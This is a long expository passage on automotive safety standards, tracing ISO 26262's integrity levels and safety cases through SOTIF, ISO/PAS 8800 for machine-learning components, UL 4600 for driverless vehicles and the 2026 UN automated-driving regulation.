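ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. IEC 61508 suits industrial plant, where a hazardous process often has a separate protection system, such as a valve that shuts when the pressure gets too high. IEC 61508's integrity levels depend on how much that system must reduce the risk. Cars fit this model badly because a brake controller is part of the machine rather than a separate protection system, suppliers develop much of the electronics, and the driver can sometimes prevent an accident after a failure.

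The automotive committee kept the general plan, in which safety work runs from hazard analysis through design and testing to use on the road. It also kept four integrity levels but changed how engineers choose them. These Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) run from A to D, with D the most demanding.

The safety case needs another explanation, because IEC 61508 has no explicit requirement for one, as the Ministry noted in its 2023 guidance.

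ISO released Parts 1 to 9 of ISO 26262 in 2011 and Part 10, which contains guidance, in 2012, according to Bridal (2014) in the System Safety mailing list discussion *Safety Case Standards and Experience*. The first edition covered passenger cars. *Industrial Experiences of Building a Safety Case in Compliance with ISO 26262*, by Dardar, Gallina and colleagues, describes work with the truck maker Scania when the standard was not yet mandatory for heavy trucks. The second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), covers all series-production road vehicles except mopeds.

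### What the safety case has to show

By the definition in Part 1 of the 2011 edition, a safety case argues that an item has a complete set of safety requirements and meets them all, with the work products of development as evidence. An item is a system, or a group of systems, that performs a vehicle function, such as electric propulsion. A work product is an output of the safety activities, such as a hazard analysis or a test report.

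Both this definition and the Ministry's make the safety case an argument supported by evidence, but the conclusions differ. A defence contractor has to show that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment, whereas a car maker has to show that a set of requirements is complete and that the item meets them. The two conclusions are close if the requirements really are complete.

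The automotive argument also covers fewer dangers. Bridal, a safety engineer at Volvo's truck division, pointed out that ISO 26262 addresses only malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, and that a complete safety case must also consider other aspects of safety. *Automotive Mechatronic Safety Argument Framework* (Rivett, 2018) makes a similar criticism about systems in which software controls mechanical parts. The argument that the 2011 edition requires covers the software and the electronic hardware, so a maker of electric power steering could satisfy it without addressing a weak steering shaft.

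### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO put the hazard analysis in Part 3, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011), which deals with the concept phase of a project. Engineers start from a hazardous event, meaning a hazard in a particular driving situation, and rate it on three scales:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
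| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

The standard gives the ASIL for each combination in a table, which engineers can reproduce by adding the three numbers. If none is zero, a total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total, or a zero on any scale, gives "QM" (quality management), which means the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough.

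Suppose a fault makes the power steering turn the wheels by itself at motorway speed. People could die (S3), many drivers spend more than a tenth of their time at such speeds (E4), and few could hold the car in its lane (C3). The three ratings add up to 10, so the steering has to meet ASIL D.

Now suppose a different fault is equally deadly and equally hard to control, but only when the car is towing a heavy trailer. If drivers tow for less than 1% of their time on the road, the exposure falls to E2, so the total is 8 and the level is B.

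Exposure measures how often the car is in the dangerous situation, regardless of how often the fault occurs, so a supplier can't get a lower ASIL by promising that its steering motor rarely fails. The Ministry of Defence followed the same logic in 2004 when it defined potential risk as the risk without mitigation.

But 00-56 also called for more evidence when a system was complex, and from 2007 when the circumstances were unfamiliar. The ASIL calculation includes neither factor. A brake controller of a type that engineers have built for thirty years gets the same level as one that relies on an untried algorithm if their failures would have the same effects. The three ratings also depend on judgement. A maker that sells most of its cars to caravan owners could hardly defend E2 in the trailer example, and E3 would raise the level to C.

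### Tables of methods

Once engineers know the ASIL, they can look up which methods the standard recommends for it. One table deals with how thoroughly tests exercise a unit of software. In the version below, "++" means highly recommended and "+" means recommended.

| What the tests should achieve | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run every statement in the code | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Take every branch of each decision | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
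| Show that each condition can change a decision by itself | + | + | + | ++ |

A company may use other methods if it explains why they meet the same requirement. In practice, the tables give a supplier the scale that defence contractors lost when the Ministry dropped software integrity levels. A firm that has run 3,000 tests can measure how many of the code's branches the tests exercised, and keep testing if the figure is too low.

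The figure shows how much of the code has run, not whether the code does the right thing. A slow test of the winch software in the earlier example could have taken every branch without revealing that the software reacted too late to sudden loads. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, called this kind of problem a "large inductive gap" between the integrity a level demands and the process evidence engineers offer for it. They proposed narrowing the gap with an explicit argument about the product, showing how the evidence gives assurance "commensurate with the required integrity".

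Tim Kelly, one of the three, listed related problems in his slides *Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011): the reasons behind prescriptive requirements are often missing, and developers know more about their products than regulators do. An engineer who doesn't know why a table recommends a method can't easily tell when it will fail to help. But with a shared table, two suppliers of the same part do at least comparable work, and an assessor can check it without much dispute. 00-56 left both matters to negotiation between the contractor and the Ministry.

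### Is a complete file an argument?

The 2011 edition was ambiguous about what a company had to hand over. Clause 6.4.6 of Part 2 stated that the safety case should "progressively compile the work products that are generated during the safety lifecycle". A manager could read this as an instruction to add each report to a folder. A message in *Safety Case Standards and Experience* rejected that reading because Part 2 makes the definitions in Part 1 binding, and Part 1 defines a safety case as an argument, so a company with only a folder does not conform to the standard. It also cited the guidance in Part 10 that a safety case has to communicate a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument".

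That reading is convincing, but many companies seem to have worked from the other one. *Safety Cases and Their Role in ISO 26262 Functional Safety Assessment* (Birch, Rivett and colleagues, 2013) reported that many of the safety cases companies had written for the standard still concentrated on process. Some were bulky documents that did little more than restate the standard's requirements.

They explained that every system that complies with ISO 26262 has the same argument behind it, which is implicit in the standard. The safety goals are to prevent or mitigate each hazardous event. A functional safety concept describes how to achieve these goals for the vehicle as a whole. A technical safety concept turns this into requirements for the electronics, which the hardware and software meet. Copying this chain into a diagram adds very little, since it is the same for every product. It is more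 useful to explain why, in a particular car, each level is enough to achieve the one above it.

Birch and colleagues illustrated the point with a simplified electric car. In the hazardous event, the car accelerates by itself during a slow manoeuvre among pedestrians. They rated this S2, E3 and C3, which gives ASIL B. Their safety goal is that acceleration must not exceed the driver's demand by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than one second. The car's controller compares two independent sensors on the accelerator pedal and checks its own torque request against the pedal's position. The inverter, which supplies power to the motor, checks that power against the controller's request. If any check detects an error, the electronics limit the output to a fixed value that keeps the car within the safety goal.

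A reviewer with a checklist could confirm that the goal has an ASIL, that requirements trace to it and that the car passed its tests. None of this explains why 1.5 m/s² is safe. With that much unwanted acceleration, a car travels an extra distance of

½ × 1.5 × t² = 0.75t² metres

in t seconds. A driver who brakes after one second has gone 0.75 metres too far, and one who takes two seconds has gone 3 metres too far and is moving nearly 11 km/h too fast. The goal permits both, because it forbids only an excess above 1.5 m/s². Whether a pedestrian is hurt therefore depends on how quickly drivers react and how close people stand to slow cars. Birch and colleagues argued that below the threshold the driver can stop before hitting anyone, so the failure has become controllable. Once someone has written that claim down, an assessor can ask for the evidence on reaction times.

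They found that car makers seldom recorded such reasoning. A supplier would deliver a long list of requirements and work products, and the car maker would learn in lengthy question-and-answer sessions that the reasons existed only in the engineers' heads. Suppliers also often designed a component years before they had a customer, so they had to guess how a car would use it. An explicit argument lets them list those guesses for the customer to confirm or reject.

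These observations come from nine authors, eight of them in industry, and from one case study with the commercial details removed. The authors did not measure whether assessors found more faults when they had an explicit argument to read. Still, their agreement about what was missing is significant because they worked for a car maker, several suppliers and engineering consultancies, which are on different sides of these contracts.

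The committee removed the ambiguity in the 2018 edition, where the safety case is "explicitly required to be based on an argument" (Ward, 2019, *MISRA publishes Guidelines for Automotive Safety Arguments*).

### MISRA's guidelines and the missing ALARP

Ward was announcing guidance from MISRA, a consortium based in Britain and best known for its rules for programming in C. A new requirement for an argument was of limited use to engineers who had never written one. MISRA observed that existing standards were generally good at describing types of evidence, but the industry had lacked practical advice on developing, reviewing and maintaining safety arguments. Its *Guidelines for Automotive Safety Arguments*, published in September 2019, contain worked examples based on the 2018 edition of ISO 26262. The CAA had filled a similar gap with argument templates in 2008.

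MISRA described the aim of such an argument as showing that the risk from a system is "within industry norms". Thomas (2019) replied to Ward's announcement the same day and objected to that phrase. He stressed that he was not a lawyer, but he read the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 as requiring people, under British criminal law, to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. An industry's norms may fall short of this. If every car maker omits a cheap sensor that would save lives, a car without it is within the norms, even though its maker could have reduced the risk at little cost.

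Ward answered that ISO 26262 requires freedom from "unreasonable risk", which he equated with the British idea of a broadly acceptable risk. He added that the standard does not recognise ALARP or any similar principle. Unlike a defence contractor with a tolerable risk, an engineer who has shown under ISO 26262 that the remaining risk is reasonable doesn't have to weigh the cost of reducing it further.

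The omission of ALARP is the clearest break with 00-56. There is no firm evidence that the committee considered ALARP and rejected it. ALARP comes from British law, and the committee was writing for companies in many countries, so the committee may have had no reason to include it.

### Harm without a fault

An automatic emergency braking system can cause an accident even when no component has malfunctioned. For example, the camera might mistake the shadow of a bridge for a stopped lorry, making the car brake hard on an empty motorway. ISO 26262 does not address the nominal performance of a system, so a complete safety case under that standard could omit this hazard.

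ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with such accidents. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Engineers look for "functional insufficiencies", which are limits in what a system can perceive or do, and for "triggering conditions", such as the shadow, that make those limits dangerous. The standard applies where safety depends on sensors and algorithms that interpret the car's surroundings, especially in emergency braking and automated driving.

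The method sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can redesign the system to cope with a known hazardous scenario, or restrict where the system may operate. They have to search for unknown ones through simulation, track tests and long drives on public roads. This is closer to a search for counter-evidence than anything in ISO 26262's definition of a safety case, because a drive that reveals a new danger is a useful result. However, developers are searching for problems in the vehicle's behaviour, whereas the Ministry, in its 2007 guidance, also asked people to attack the reasoning. In 2019 Ward reported that the people developing the SOTIF approach were also considering principles similar to ALARP.

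### An argument for AI in a vehicle

Machine learning makes the method tables harder to use. An engineer can count the branches of ordinary code that a test runs, but a neural network's behaviour depends on numerical settings learned in training, so running all of its code shows little about whether it can recognise a cyclist.

ISO responded in December 2024 with *Road vehicles* (ISO/PAS 8800), a "publicly available specification". The committee explained in the introduction that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for anyone to set detailed requirements for the process or the product, so it concentrated on principles for writing a "project-specific assurance argument" about a vehicle's AI elements. One chapter covers the context of these arguments, the categories of evidence, the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and how to evaluate the result. Other chapters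 cover data, testing, safety analysis and measures during operation, including periodic re-evaluation of the argument.

The committee had therefore concluded, much as the Ministry of Defence had, that when nobody knows which methods are sufficient for an unfamiliar technology, the developer has to argue that its own methods are. This conclusion also fits the distinction that Maibaum and colleagues drew between normal and radical design. Method tables work for ordinary vehicle software because engineers have written a great deal of it, but they have no comparable experience with neural networks.

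*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through an example in which a camera and a neural network detect stop signs for a self-driving car. Engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles. They use this limit and the car's braking distance to derive requirements for the network. It must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. Another requirement limits false detections, which could make the car brake suddenly and cause a rear-end collision.

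The engineers next translate these requirements into a single measure they can use in training, "mean average precision", which combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. The network must score at least 0.90, including in rain, fog, glare and poor light and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. Hawkins noted that someone must justify this threshold by showing that a network that reaches it also meets the original requirements. Otherwise a good score for position could hide too many missed signs.

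The safety case also needs an argument about the data. In the example, about 52,000 images come from German roads, but the vehicle will drive in Britain. The team removed images of signs that British drivers never see and checked that the German camera was comparable with the one on the vehicle. There were too few pictures of heavy rain, so they made synthetic ones and inspected a random sample. People outside the development team then assembled a separate set of images for the final tests, including combinations that human drivers find difficult. The chosen network kept its score of 0.90 until artificial haze reached 0.5 on the test's scale. If the car may encounter thicker fog, the engineers have to improve the network or prevent the car from driving itself in those conditions.

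The example gives too little attention to how detection failures are distributed across signs. Suppose a network detects nineteen of twenty stop signs in every frame where they appear, but never detects the twentieth, which is behind a branch. If the car spends the same time approaching each sign, the network succeeds in 95% of frames and meets the requirement as worded, but the car will drive past one stop sign in twenty without stopping. Hawkins pointed out that the car has many chances to detect each sign, which helps if the failures are scattered at random but not if they all fall on the same sign. The argument for the vehicle would have to show that such failures are rare, or that another source, such as a map, would catch them.

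PAS 8800 also addresses unfavourable evidence more directly than ISO 26262's definition of a safety case does. Engineers must identify any case in which the AI system fails to meet its safety requirements, or meets them for only part of its possible inputs, and report it to the people responsible for the larger system. The list of known insufficiencies is a required work product. A duty to report these limits addresses one of the failures in the Nimrod safety case, provided that the recipients act on the report.

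### The third edition

ISO is revising ISO 26262 again. The German standards body DIN reports in *Road vehicles* that work on the new Part 2, which contains the safety case requirement, began on 21 October 2024 and has produced a draft international standard, which national bodies vote on before ISO can publish it. ISO's *Road vehicles* lists a twelve-week ballot on Part 8 starting on 14 October 2026, which would end in early January 2027. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the certification company UL expected publication in 2027 and listed AI among the topics for revision. That date is still plausible if the ballots go well. Until publication, the 2018 edition remains in force.

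### Where the safety case came from

ISO 26262 is later than Issue 3 of 00-56, so borrowing was possible, but the other signs point mainly to the University of York.

The best evidence is the wording of Part 10, which describes a safety case as a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument". Kelly had used the same phrase in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, a 2003 paper that quotes Defence Standard 00-55, and he presented the paper to car engineers at the 2004 congress of the Society of Automotive Engineers. The phrase is too distinctive to be a coincidence, and it is older than Issue 3. The automotive definition does not include the Ministry's own formula, a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case".

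The people who explained the standard to the industry also had York connections. Habli, Ibarra, Roger Rivett and Kelly (2010) developed a safety case for an air suspension system while ISO 26262 was still a draft. Their paper, *Model-Based Assurance for Justifying Automotive Functional Safety*, cited Kelly's doctoral thesis, and Rivett later took his own doctorate at York. *Assurance of Automotive Safety* (Palin and Habli, 2010) cited a 1997 paper by Kelly and McDermid on reusable safety arguments. Ibrahim Habli of York also co-wrote the 2011 paper with Palin, Ward and Rivett, and the 2013 paper with Birch, Rivett and others. The 2013 paper has twelve references, including Kelly's congress paper and an early account of Adelard's method, but no defence standard. Hawkins, also at York, belongs to the British committee that follows the ISO subcommittee responsible for these standards.

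Most of these links concern how people interpreted ISO 26262, not how it was written. Only the phrase in Part 10 connects York with the text of the first edition, and it appears in guidance. Engineers from several countries worked on the standard, and some of them may have learned about safety cases elsewhere.

A second, older British route ran through MISRA, which began in the early 1990s as a project in the government's SafeIT programme, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. SafeIT was also the name of the 1990 consultation that produced the framework behind the CAA's air traffic rules. Car engineers, air traffic regulators and defence officials therefore had access to the same ideas more than a decade before the Ministry issued its goal-based standard.

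The safety case in ISO 26262 most probably came from this wider British practice, mainly through York. Defence contributed to that practice through the 1997 version of 00-55 and military projects that used Kelly's notation. Issue 3 of 00-56 may have made safety cases more familiar to engineers who worked in both industries, but no part of ISO 26262 depends on it. The ASILs and method tables came from IEC 61508, and the Ministry had moved away from that kind of grading before car makers adopted it.

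## How did the argued safety case enter standards for autonomous vehicles?

The ASIL calculation gives a hazard a lower grade if drivers can usually keep control when it occurs. Suppose a car loses engine power on a motorway. People could die (S3) and cars spend much of their time on such roads (E4), but almost any driver can steer onto the hard shoulder (C1). These ratings add up to 8, which gives ASIL B. If the car has no driver and engineers rate the same failure C3, the total is 10, which gives ASIL D. The higher grade requires more rigorous development, but it does not determine how the car will reach the hard shoulder by itself.

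*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes repairing the calculation by adding two measures alongside controllability: how robust the system is in scenarios already known to be unsafe, and how well other road users can anticipate the car's movements. UL 4600, an American standard published in April 2020, takes a broader approach. It requires developers to argue in a safety case that the whole vehicle is safe without a driver. Its definition of a safety case comes from Defence Standard 00-56.

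### What the driver used to do

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) described four jobs that safety engineers had traditionally left to the driver. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was the lead technical contributor to UL 4600, and William Widen is a law professor at the University of Miami.

Human drivers cope with situations nobody planned for, but automated vehicles can fail in them. One robotaxi following an articulated bus tracked the front half, ignored the back half and drove into it. Engineers can correct that fault, but public roads contain a very large number of hazards that are each extremely rare, so some will still be unaddressed when the cars enter service.

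Drivers also decide when conditions are too bad to continue. Engineers call the conditions a system can handle its "operational design domain". A driverless car must detect by itself that it has left this domain, and respond sensibly if a storm arrives mid-journey. This is difficult for machine learning, because a network may not detect that its training data lacked something important.

The third job is fitting in with everyone else. Emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. Often the car had stopped because its software could not determine how to proceed. Stopping may protect the passengers, but it can block a fire engine. Nobody definitively showed that these incidents had injured anyone.

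Finally, drivers are expected to obey the law. One manufacturer had to recall a driving system that it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Koopman and Widen argued that the public would reject a car designed to break traffic law even if a study found that rolling stops prevented some rear-end collisions.

ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, so it does not deal well with a car that stops in front of a fire engine while working as designed. ISO 21448 covers more of these problems, but it still focuses mainly on dangerous behaviour by the vehicle itself. Koopman and Widen acknowledged that human drivers make all the same mistakes. Their examples are individual incidents, which show that the problems are real but not whether robotaxis cause them more often than people do.

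### A safety case with prompts

Underwriters Laboratories, the non-profit body that issued UL 4600, is separate from the certification company UL. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the project grew out of a talk in April 2018 by Mike Wagner, chief executive of the safety firm Edge Case Research. A month earlier, an Uber test vehicle had struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A panel of 31 experts, including developers, insurers, academics and government officials, later approved the standard.

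In a presentation on mine automation, Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of Edge Case Research, described safety claims as answers to the question "What does safe mean?" Developers can answer it themselves, a freedom that defence contractors did not have because the Ministry of Defence had its own definition of a safe system, which included ALARP. UL 4600 defines "safe" as having an acceptable remaining risk, and developers set out what is acceptable in their own safety cases.

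Developers have less freedom over which subjects to discuss. Most of the standard's 281 pages consist of requirements followed by "prompt elements", or topics to consider. The panel graded each prompt as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. The topics include lightning striking a moving car and black tyre treads on fresh black asphalt. Developers can leave out topics that do not apply to their vehicle. According to the part of the scope reproduced by GlobalSpec, a standards catalogue, the standard also covers the actions of cargo handlers and maintenance staff, software updates and the vehicle's retirement.

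The lists also include pitfalls, which are common ways to make a weak argument look sound. In *Pitfall*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) described the pitfall of relying on compliance with an unsuitable standard. For example, a company might follow ISO 26262 perfectly and still know very little about whether its cameras can recognise a cyclist.

UL 4600 prescribes topics but leaves the methods open. Developers are therefore less likely to overlook a known danger, which was a risk for inexperienced firms under purely goal-based rules. But any list reflects what its writers have already seen. Underwriters Laboratories tried to reduce this problem by planning frequent updates, and published new editions in 2022 and 2023. The 2022 edition dealt with, among other things, how people approach, enter and leave the vehicle safely.

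One highly recommended prompt is to add up the risks from all hazards. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require this, and car makers usually treat each hazard separately. Suppose a car has 200 independent hazards, each of which causes a serious accident once in 100 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each running ten hours a day, would have an accident from a given hazard about every 27 years, but one from any of the 200 hazards about every 50 days.

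Relevant experts on the development team assess the technical content of the safety case, and a separate assessor then mainly audits whether it is complete and traceable. According to Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessor must be independent but can work for the developer, though Koopman encouraged developers to use an outside firm. The Nimrod inquiry had criticised auditors who checked the process and neglected the substance, and an assessor who looks only for missing sections could repeat that mistake.

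### The borrowed definition

UL 4600 takes its definition of a safety case from the Ministry of Defence, including the phrase "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" and the limit to "a given application in a given environment". Koopman and Widen named 00-56 as the source and cited Issue 7, from 2017. One of them helped produce UL 4600, so their account is much better evidence of borrowing than similar wording alone. The drafters had also cited that issue in 2019, when they first described their approach.

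The rest of UL 4600 is harder to trace to defence. The drafters' references in 2019 also included standards for industrial electronics, railway software, civil aircraft and American military systems. Koopman and Widen reported that the drafters had reconciled their definitions with standards from other fields and made them compatible with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. UL 4600 did not adopt ALARP along with the definition, because developers set their own level of acceptable risk. The phrase "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" was in the Ministry's text by 2007, but the drafters took it from a 2017 issue, so they may not have read the 2004 standard.

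By 2024 Koopman wanted to change the safety case definition that UL 4600 had borrowed. He and Widen objected to the phrase "a given environment" because it assumes that somebody else, usually a human operator, will keep the system in that environment. They proposed removing the phrase, replacing "valid" with "sound", and requiring the argument to cover a comprehensive set of "safety constraints", which could include legal and ethical limits as well as limits on risk. In February 2025, Koopman asked in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* whether the definition was "broken".

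A careful developer could meet the objection without new wording by making "the car does not drive in thick fog" a safety requirement. Koopman and Widen wanted the definition itself to include the broader duty because they expected companies seeking to comply at low cost to choose the narrowest reading available. Automotive companies had already read ISO 26262 this way, taking "compile the work products" as permission to hand over a folder of reports.

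### Pedestrians at night

The example of a hypothetical robotaxi company shows how the parts of a UL 4600 safety case fit together. The company wants to operate on city streets at night at up to 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second). One of its claims is that the car detects pedestrians in its path early enough to stop.

The software takes half a second to react, during which the car travels about 7 metres. If the car then brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road, it needs a further

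13.9² / (2 × 4) ≈ 24 metres.

The total is 31 metres, so the company requires detection at 35 metres. It allows one late detection in every 10,000 encounters with pedestrians. In its argument, the company has to explain why 35 metres leaves enough room, why one late detection in 10,000 is acceptable and why the tests resemble the streets where the car will drive.

The company needs at least two measurements as evidence. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that the voting draft of UL 4600 required false negative and false positive rates to support a claim that perception works acceptably. A false negative is a person the system misses, and a false positive is an object it detects that is not there. The company has to report both because a system that detected pedestrians everywhere would never miss one but would keep braking for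 no reason.

The company records 30,000 night-time encounters without a late detection. The 3/T rule for failure-free testing also works for counts, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3/30,000, or one in 10,000, which just meets the target.

However, everyone in the tests wore ordinary clothes. Koopman and Widen warned that a system trained on too few people in yellow might not recognise a construction worker as a person. Suppose workers in yellow make up 1% of the pedestrians whom the robotaxis meet at night, and the system detects 2% of them late. Even if it detects everyone else on time, the overall rate is

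0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002,

or two in 10,000, which is twice the limit. The test results are accurate, but they do not represent the street. An engineer looking for defeaters might have noticed this by asking who was missing from the tests.

If nobody questions an error in the safety case before launch, the company may still discover it afterwards. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines these as measurements with a threshold, each tied to a claim in the safety case. If a measurement is on the wrong side of its threshold, the claim is false. A camera's miss rate is not an indicator by itself, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the car's other sensors.

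For the robotaxis, the indicator could be the number of late detections per 10,000 night-time encounters, with a threshold of one. The cars can measure this without a collision. When the software first detects a person at 20 metres, it can check in the stored lidar data whether that person was already visible at 35 metres.

Suppose the fleet has 10,000 such encounters a night. It will average two late detections a night, but one night with two is weak evidence of a problem, since a fleet exactly at the limit would have two or more on about a quarter of nights. After thirty nights the company can expect about 60 late detections, where the limit allows 30. A fleet at the limit would almost never have that many by chance. Koopman and Kane made the same point about a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres. A single incident may be the one the budget allows, so the company has to look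 at the whole fleet's history.

*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) distinguished "leading" indicators such as this one from "lagging" indicators such as collisions. If one late detection in 1,000 ends in a collision, the fleet will have a collision about every seventeen months, but the leading indicator will reveal the problem within a month. This works only if the recordings contain the evidence. If the software that checks the lidar data also fails to recognise the worker, the log will show no problem until somebody is hurt.

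### Compared with the defence clause

In 2007, clause 13.6 of Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4 required contractors to follow up data that might refute the safety case.

| | Clause 13.6, 2007 | Safety performance indicators |
|---|---|---|
| What people monitor | Data from the system's use | Chosen measurements from design, testing and use |
| What counts against a claim | People judge this when the data arrive | A threshold that the developer has set |
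| What happens next | Establish the true situation, take remedial action, revise the case | Find the cause, correct it, update the case |

Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder to explain away bad results. A company that had already written "one in 10,000" would find it awkward to call two in 10,000 normal. The Nimrod project had no such commitment for fuel leaks, and its safety case gave a leak rate that the aircraft's maintenance history contradicted. But an indicator covers only the claim it is attached to. Clause 13.6 was broader, applying to any data that might refute the argument or evidence, so a developer would do well to combine indicators with a requirement like it.

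Koopman and Kane connected the term with aviation, where it refers to measurements of operations and safety management, and described their own definition as broader. They did not mention 00-56, so the indicators probably reached UL 4600 from aviation, although they serve the same purpose as the defence clause.

### How companies used the approach

Some developers were writing safety cases before UL 4600 existed. Uber's self-driving division published a "Safety Case Framework" on 16 July 2019 and allowed anyone to reuse it. Its top-level claim was that Uber's vehicles were "sufficiently safe to be on public roads". Nat Beuse, the division's head of safety, joined the UL 4600 panel, so the company and the standard could influence each other.

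In 2020, the year UL 4600 came out, the robotaxi company Waymo published *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, which described the standard as goal-based and "explicitly non-prescriptive" about the overall design process. According to Wagner and Carlan, safety cases had become best practice for autonomous vehicles by 2024. Wagner was hardly neutral, since his firm had helped to create UL 4600 and worked with companies that used it.

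Wagner and Carlan published the first nine levels of their own template because they held that safety should not be a competitive advantage. Its top claim is that the autonomous driver is "safe enough to operate in the considered operational design domain". Three arguments support this claim: the organisation has a sound safety culture, engineers designed and tested the system rigorously, and the company deals properly with hazards that emerge in service. Wagner and Carlan traced the safety case to British rules for hazardous chemical sites and took safety management from American aviation, though they also repeated the defence definition.

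The third line of argument is necessary because a company can't establish its accident rate before launch. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the 3/T rule, a company would need 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse. A hundred cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year would take 60 years.

The template takes its criterion for launch from *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), by Koopman and Wagner. A company may launch when testing, rigorous engineering, monitoring and a good safety culture together justify expecting the risk to be low enough, and it must then keep checking that expectation. Wagner and Carlan wanted every indicator to be within its threshold at launch, and thought that a violation might require grounding the fleet.

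This is a reasonable way to deal with missing data, but it exposes the public to risk while the company collects that data. It also depends on the company's willingness to stop its cars. Wagner and Carlan warned developers not to set low standards at launch and rely on later updates to fix the faults.

Outsiders cannot easily find out whether assessors catch weak arguments. Under UL 4600, a developer doesn't have to show its safety case to the public or to any third party. The assessment report states how far the company has met the standard's requirements but does not include the case. The company receives no special certificate and may not even announce that it complies. Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". The published frameworks help other engineers structure an argument, but they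 contain too little evidence for anyone to judge a particular car.

### A standard without a pass mark

*Intent and key principles*, by the standards body UL, explains that UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020), a survey of testing methods, identifies this as the standard's limitation.

Suppose the robotaxi company allowed one late detection in 100 encounters instead of one in 10,000. It would need only 300 encounters without a late detection to support the claim, and its fleet could detect 100 people late every night without exceeding the limit. The safety case could be just as complete and traceable as before. A good assessor would question the target, but UL 4600 gives no figure that they could use to reject it.

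"We're not standardizing the product", Koopman answered in Mobility Engineering Technology. "We're standardizing the safety case." In 2020 the industry had not settled on a technology or a way of testing it, so a numerical test might have suited one design and been meaningless for another. Developers could choose how to make a car safe, but the standard set rules for how they argued that it was safe. Koopman also pointed out that "acceptably safe" would never mean a loss rate of zero.

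This justifies leaving out detailed performance tests, but not omitting a minimum level of safety. A company has a commercial reason to choose an easy target, and an assessor it employs may be reluctant to object. Koopman's own later work supports that concern. He and Widen noted that UL 4600 gives those writing a safety case latitude to decide what "safe" means, and in a separate 2024 paper they set out criteria, all of which an acceptably safe vehicle should meet. It should be at least as safe as a human driver in comparable conditions, avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, and never drive in a way that would be negligent for a person. It should also conform to industry standards, satisfy regulators on specific risks and address ethical concerns.

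They wanted several criteria because a single average can hide an unacceptable result. In one of their hypothetical cases, driverless cars halve total road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. A safety case that claimed only fewer deaths overall would be correct, but many people would still object to the cars.

The evidence for even that simple claim was disputed. In July 2023, Koopman (2023) told a US House committee that no independently vetted data showed that automated driving improved safety. His testimony describes the evidence at the time, when robotaxi fleets were much smaller than they are now.

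### Safety cases in vehicle law

Regulators can set the minimum level of performance that UL 4600 lacks. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules approved regulations requiring manufacturers to submit a safety case for automated driving systems. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), these systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

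The forum held two votes on identical rules because its members belong to two overlapping treaties. As The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains, a vehicle made in one country under the 1958 agreement can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China are outside that agreement and voted for the version under the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition.

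The regulation under the 1958 agreement is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

A manufacturer's safety case must contain claims, arguments and evidence that the system meets the requirements and is free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system, record safety data in the vehicle, and report critical and significant events in service. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with a single numerical test of performance. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation,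 reports that a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

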